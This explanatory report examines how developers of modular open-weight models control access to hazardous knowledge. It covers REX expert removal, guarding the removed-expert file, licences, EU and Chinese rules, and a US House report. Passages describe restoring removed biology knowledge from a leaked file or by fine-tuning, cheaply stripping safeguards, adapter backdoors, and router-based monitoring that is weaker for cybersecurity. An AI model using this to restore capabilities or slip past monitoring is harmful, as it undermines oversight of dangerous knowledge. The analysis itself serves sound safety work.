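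The next table shows what each group would get. It gives percentage scores on WMDP, the test of dangerous knowledge, after the same further fine-tuning of every model. Random guessing scores 25.

| Subject and model | Original model | Version for approved users | Public version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, Qwen3.5 | 84.0 | 81.7 | 42.8 |
| Biology, Intern-S2 | 84.5 | 78.6 | 55.0 |
| Biology, Gemma 4 | 78.8 | 76.4 | 41.3 |
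| Cybersecurity, Qwen3.5 | 55.3 | 50.3 | 27.3 |
| Cybersecurity, Intern-S2 | 59.1 | 55.8 | 29.8 |
| Cybersecurity, Gemma 4 | 51.1 | 45.1 | 34.0 |

The version for approved users scores only 2 to 6 points below the original model. The gap between the two versions ranges from 39 points for Qwen3.5 on biology to 11 points for Gemma 4 on cybersecurity, where vetting customers would achieve much less.

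With modules, a developer can offer different access profiles without training a separate model for each, but it would still have to test them. Ten modules that can each be turned on or off would give 1,024 profiles, any of which might behave unexpectedly. A host that processes many customers' requests together would also have to apply each account's settings to the right tokens, because a mistake could give one customer access to another's module.

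Hosts would still need classifiers and monitoring. An approved customer could misuse the module or train another model on its answers. An ordinary customer could paste virology papers into the prompt.

The table below separates current practice from research.

| Practice | Status in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Refusal training and classifiers | In use |
| Vetting customers for access to whole models | In use |
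| Switching modules on and off for each account | Research only |
| Publishing weights under a licence | In use |
| Deleting sensitive modules before publishing weights | Research only |

### Guarding the removed experts

A developer who uses REX ends up with a public model and a small file containing the experts removed from it. Jin and colleagues say the developer holds this file and decides who gets the full version. They do not explain how to guard the file, so the risks described here are inferences from how the method works.

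The experts that REX adds to Qwen3.5 are easy to steal because they fit in a small file. They contain at most about 1.1 billion weights, or about 2 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, compared with 70 gigabytes for the whole model.

A thief with the file can download the public model and put the experts back without any training, which restores nearly all of Qwen3.5's original biology score. A leak would therefore let people undo the removal in any copy of the public model already downloaded, and the developer could not repair those copies. The stolen experts might also work in later versions of the same model, as adapters sometimes do.

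Destroying the file would prevent a leak, but it would also end access for approved users. The developer needs the experts for later training too, because REX resists fine-tuning best when the developer restores them before that training and removes them again afterwards. The file can't stay in a vault if engineers have to load it onto a training cluster for every update.

The developer must guard the original model just as carefully, since it contains the same knowledge. This is no longer possible for the three models in the experiments, Qwen3.5, Intern-S2 and Gemma 4, because they were already open-weight models and anyone who wants the removed knowledge can download the originals. REX can restrict access only if a developer applies it before the first release.

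The safest arrangement is probably for the developer to keep the experts on its own servers and let approved users send queries. If it instead gives the full model to ten laboratories, the security of the knowledge depends on the least careful one. As a compromise, it could give each laboratory an encrypted copy and split the key with an outside body, so that neither could load the experts alone. This would control when a laboratory starts the model, but it might not stop an insider from copying the weights while they are in use.

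A useful log would record who loaded the experts, when, and for which account. It could also record the router's weights, to show which requests relied on those experts. After REX training, the added experts received most of the router's weight on hazardous biology text and at most about 20 per cent on general text, so a host could review any conversation in which their share stayed above half. That threshold would be less reliable for cybersecurity, where their average share was below half even on hazardous text. The log would also need protection, since Nuriyev and Kulp showed that routing records can reveal what customers wrote.

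After a leak, the developer could warn the authorities and stop distributing the matching public model, but it could not recover the leaked copies. A developer that never intends to offer the full version can avoid this risk by filtering the training data, because then there is no file of removed knowledge to leak.

### What a licence can enforce

When someone breaks the licence of an open-weight model, the owner has to rely on courts and hosting platforms to enforce it, because there is no account to close. Licences therefore work best against businesses that operate openly and have money to lose.

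The Kimi K3 licence requires a separate agreement only from large sellers of model access. Moonshot AI defines this business, "Model as a Service", as giving others meaningful control over the model's inputs, parameters or training data. A cloud company that sells API access to K3 would meet this definition. A travel agency whose booking assistant runs on K3 probably would not, because the definition excludes products that only use the model within particular features. It also excludes services that merely pass requests to another host.

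Another clause requires products with more than 100 million monthly users or more than US$20 million in monthly revenue to display the name "Kimi K3" prominently. Neither rule applies to customers of Moonshot AI's service or of its certified partners.

Both rules also cover modified versions. The version of Kimi K3 with three-quarters of its experts deleted carries the same licence, as runrunway notes in the model card.

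The licence does not prohibit removing safeguards, extracting experts or retraining the model on dangerous material. It sets terms for payment and credit, and leaves misuse to the law. Moonshot AI can at least identify the businesses it most wants to charge. When Willison (2026) wrote about the licence in July, seven companies were already offering K3 through the marketplace OpenRouter.

MiniMax M2.7's stricter licence, which limits the purposes for which people may modify the model, covers far more users. But MiniMax can't see what someone does with the weights on a private computer, and a licence is unlikely to deter a person planning a crime.

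### Gated downloads and reduced releases

A developer can require people to identify themselves and wait for approval before they download the weights. But if one approved person publishes the files, others can download them without approval.

A gate is therefore much more useful for a few recipients than for many. Suppose each approved recipient independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of leaking the weights. With $n$ recipients, the probability that none of them does is

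$$0.999^{\,n}.$$

If each recipient independently has a 0.1 per cent chance of leaking its copy, the chance that nobody leaks is 98 per cent for 20 laboratories, but less than 1 per cent for 5,000 developers. Giving each recipient a slightly different copy might help the owner identify the source of a leak, but only after it had happened.

In a reduced release, the developer publishes the model without its sensitive modules. Unlike a licence or a gate, this does not depend on the recipients' cooperation, because they never receive the modules. Recipients can try to retrain the model on the missing subject, and how hard that is depends on how well the removal worked.

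A developer could combine these methods by publishing the reduced version for everyone, hosting the full version for vetted customers, and giving the full version's weights to a few approved laboratories. The public could then study and adapt most of the model, while the developer could still close the accounts of customers who misused the rest.

### When a modifier becomes responsible under EU law

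Anyone who prunes, merges or retrains a model may take on legal duties. The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of models with "systemic risk", a category meant for the most capable models, must also assess and reduce those risks, report serious incidents and secure the weights. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than $10^{25}$ arithmetic operations.

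Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), someone who modifies another company's model in principle becomes a provider if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As an indicator, the guidelines count a modifier as a provider if the modification takes more than a third as much training computation as the original model did.

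For modifiers who can neither find out nor estimate how much computation the original model took, the limit is a third of $10^{25}$ operations if that model has systemic risk and a third of $10^{23}$ if it does not.

Pruning and merging come nowhere near these limits. Running a model takes about two operations per active parameter for each token, and training takes about six. For the pruned Kimi K3, runrunway processed 1.42 million calibration tokens with a model that has 104 billion active parameters. That comes to

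$$2\times(1.04\times10^{11})\times(1.42\times10^{6})\approx3\times10^{17}$$

operations, even if calibration counts as training. The next table compares this with other modifications. The first three rows are estimates.

| Modification or limit | Operations |
|---|---|
| Mixing all the weights of two 671-billion-parameter models | $2\times10^{12}$ |
| Choosing which experts to delete from Kimi K3 | $3\times10^{17}$ |
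| Fine-tuning the public Qwen3.5 on 250 million tokens | $5\times10^{18}$ |
| Fallback limit for an ordinary general-purpose model | $3.3\times10^{22}$ |
| Fallback limit for a model with systemic risk | $3.3\times10^{24}$ |

Pruning K3 took about 100,000 times less computation than even the lower limit, yet it destroyed the model's ability to write Chinese. The fine-tuning in the third row restored much of the biology knowledge that REX had removed. Both seem to have changed capability significantly, which is the principle behind the rule, but neither would meet the computation test.

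The Commission chose a relative limit because the same amount of new training data takes more computation on a larger model. The limit makes sense for further training, where computation roughly indicates how much a model has learned, but little sense for deletion or merging, which can change a model greatly with almost no training.

Because the limit is only indicative, the European Commission could in theory treat a drastically pruned model as a new one, but its *General FAQ* makes this seem unlikely. It says that modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, specifically when they exceed the one-third limit. It also says that the guidelines are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Commission expects few modifications to reach the limit at present and may change its approach as the technology develops.

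*A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025), written for the Commission's research centre, examines an alternative. The framework can use direct measurements of how a modification changes a model's capabilities or its answers to individual questions, or indirect measures such as computation and data. Direct measurement would catch the damage to the pruned K3's Chinese if someone tested it in Chinese. But testing is expensive, and a hobbyist who can prune a model in a day may be unable to run a full set of tests before and after.

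Even a modifier who exceeds the limit has duties only for the modification, such as documenting the changes and the new training data. But if the original model has systemic risk, the modified one is presumed to have it too, and the modifier must notify the Commission. A company that builds a pruned model into a product may have separate duties as the provider of an AI system, regardless of the amount of computation used.

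### What the EU rules mean for owners of modular models

The one-third limit does not apply to a developer that modifies its own model. The law firm Orrick explains in its *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) that the original provider's later changes are part of the same model's lifecycle and never create a new model. Deleting a virology module before release would therefore probably leave the developer's duties unchanged.

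Deletion would probably not take a powerful model out of the systemic-risk class either. The European Commission does not accept safeguards as a reason to exclude a model with the highest level of capabilities, though they can count towards the provider's duty to reduce risk. A model without virology knowledge could still be among the best at programming and science, so it might remain in the class even if the Commission accepted a developer's argument that deletion removes a capability and is therefore more than a safeguard.

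If a customer fine-tunes a model through the host's interface, the Commission considers control of the weights an important factor in deciding who modified the model. By the same reasoning, a host that switches modules on for a customer would probably remain responsible for the result.

The AI Office, which enforces these rules for the Commission, treats the theft of model parameters as a serious incident that providers of systemic-risk models must report. It does not say how many parameters a thief has to take for the theft to qualify. A leak of REX's removed experts would presumably count, since a small file could restore most of the missing knowledge.

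Providers of openly licensed models are exempt from some of the documentation duties, unless the model has systemic risk. To qualify, the licence must allow everyone to use, modify and redistribute the model. Kimi K3's licence probably does not qualify, because the Commission rules out separate commercial licences for particular uses and extra terms that depend on the number of users. Willison notes that Moonshot AI calls K3 "open weight" and never "open source".

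The exemption allows some controls. A developer may verify users before they download the weights, as long as the checks do not discriminate unfairly, for example by country of origin. A licence may also restrict uses that pose a significant risk to public safety. The Commission permits optional paid services alongside the free model, including premium versions with more features. A developer might therefore be able to release a reduced version for free and sell the full one, but the full version would not be exempt because its weights would not be public.

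Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine providers and order them to withdraw a model from the market. Such an order can stop a company from selling or distributing the model, but it cannot delete copies on private computers.

### China's draft export controls

In October 2026, China proposed adding 40 technologies to its export control list, 23 of them in AI. EconoTimes' *China Drafts Controls on 23 AI Technologies, Separates Service Access* (2026) says the draft distinguishes between transferring technology and providing access to it. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the controls would cover models containing restricted technology when they are deployed abroad, but not access through websites, apps or programming interfaces.

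Treating hosted access and exported weights differently makes sense, because a Chinese company can cut off a foreign customer but can't take back weights on a foreign server. Technology already public through open-source releases or academic papers would be exempt. Other open-source exports would still need a license, but through a simplified process.

The exemption should cover the published weights of models such as Kimi K3, but it is less clear whether it would cover a new part for an existing model. If a company trained an expert with a restricted technique and published it for use in K3, only the base model would already have been public, so the company might need a licence for the expert alone.

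The strictest proposals concern models trained on sensitive national data. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that China's draft export controls would ban exports of the core technologies of these models and of AI agents that serve defence, core government work or important information infrastructure. A developer that had confined sensitive data to one expert, as FlexOlmo does, might argue that the rest of its model was free to export. Regulators would need good evidence that the other weights had learned nothing from the data.

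Public consultation on the draft closed on 15 November, but exporters have had to register some technology transfers since the day it was published. The commerce ministry says one purpose is to prevent misuse, including by systems that can write and alter malicious software on their own. Reuters reported in July that officials were discussing with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI whether to restrict foreign access to the most advanced Chinese models.

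### The US House report on Chinese models

On 20 November 2026, the Republican chairs of two US House committees published a report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. The investigation examined where the models came from, how they were trained and whether Chinese developers had distilled American models without permission, according to the House Select Committee on China's *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026).

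The chairs compare the models with network equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE, which Congress later paid billions of dollars to replace. They consider models harder to remove because people can download, adapt and rename one, then build it into other products without disclosing its origin. Pruning and merging make removal harder still, since each produces a new file that may not match the original.

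The House Homeland Security Committee also argues that safeguards on open weights offer little protection. In September 2026, an American developer reported that the newest open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu could build complete cyberattacks about as well as Mythos Preview. According to the report, anyone can remove the safeguards from Zhipu's model with a few thousand dollars of computation.

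*US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) lists several of the report's 12 recommendations, including barring Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and creating an "AI bill of materials", a list of the components in an AI product. For a modular model, a useful list would name the base model, every adapter and all the models that any merged weights came from. It would depend on suppliers' honesty, although fingerprints could help check some entries.

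A ban would also need a rule for mixed models. An American company might add its own adapter to a Chinese base model, or a Chinese adapter to an American one. Nearly all the weights come from China in the first case and very few in the second, but even a small adapter can contain a backdoor. A limit on the share of Chinese weights would therefore be a poor way to control risk.

### How much to release

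The main argument for open release is that users don't have to depend on the developer. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* points out that users can run an open-weight model on their own computers, study how it works and modify it. A hospital can keep patients' records on its own machines, and a company can continue to use a model after its developer withdraws it. Techstrong.it notes that hosted models limit how customers can modify or independently deploy them.

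Open weights also help security research. Jin and colleagues developed REX on three open-weight models, and Meng and colleagues tested their safeguards on four. Both groups had to change the weights, which query access alone doesn't allow. If all models were only hosted, most research on removable modules would be left to the companies that own the models.

There is also a strategic argument for open release. In *Open Models, Soft Power, and the Spectrum of U.S.-China Artificial Intelligence Competition*, Daniels and Dohmen (2026) recommend more support for open American models and incentives for permissive licences, to counter the influence China gains by spreading its technology. The House chairs partly agree. They want to restrict Chinese models, but also call for an American open-weight initiative so that companies have an affordable alternative.

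The main argument for limiting releases is that a release cannot be reversed, and its dangers may be discovered later. By contrast, a developer can switch off a hosted model the same day it finds a serious problem. CNAS (2026), a US think tank, reports that Chinese systems can already contribute meaningfully to offensive cyber operations. It argues for judging models by what they can do, not just by how far they trail the best American ones, and the same standard suits reduced releases.

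Outsiders can still copy some capabilities of a hosted model. The House report says Chinese developers used fraudulent accounts to collect answers from American models and copy their abilities. Withholding a module from ordinary accounts would limit this copying, because those accounts could not collect answers that depended on the module.

Reduced releases could preserve many of the benefits of openness, but honest users would lose some useful capabilities. With REX, for example, the public version of Qwen3.5 became much worse at ordinary biology and health questions. A well-known university could probably get vetted access to the full version, but a small clinic or an independent researcher in a poor country might find that much harder. The developer would usually decide who gets access.

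Whether withholding a module is worth the drawbacks depends on what else people can download. If an equally capable model is already public, withholding the module mainly inconveniences people who follow the rules. If the new model is well ahead in the sensitive subject, withholding the module delays misuse until other developers catch up. In the case of Mythos Preview and Zhipu's model, catching up took about five months. A delay of that length is useful in cybersecurity because defenders can use the stronger model to find and repair weaknesses before attackers have anything comparable. It is less useful in biology, where developing a vaccine or preparing hospitals for a new disease can take much longer.
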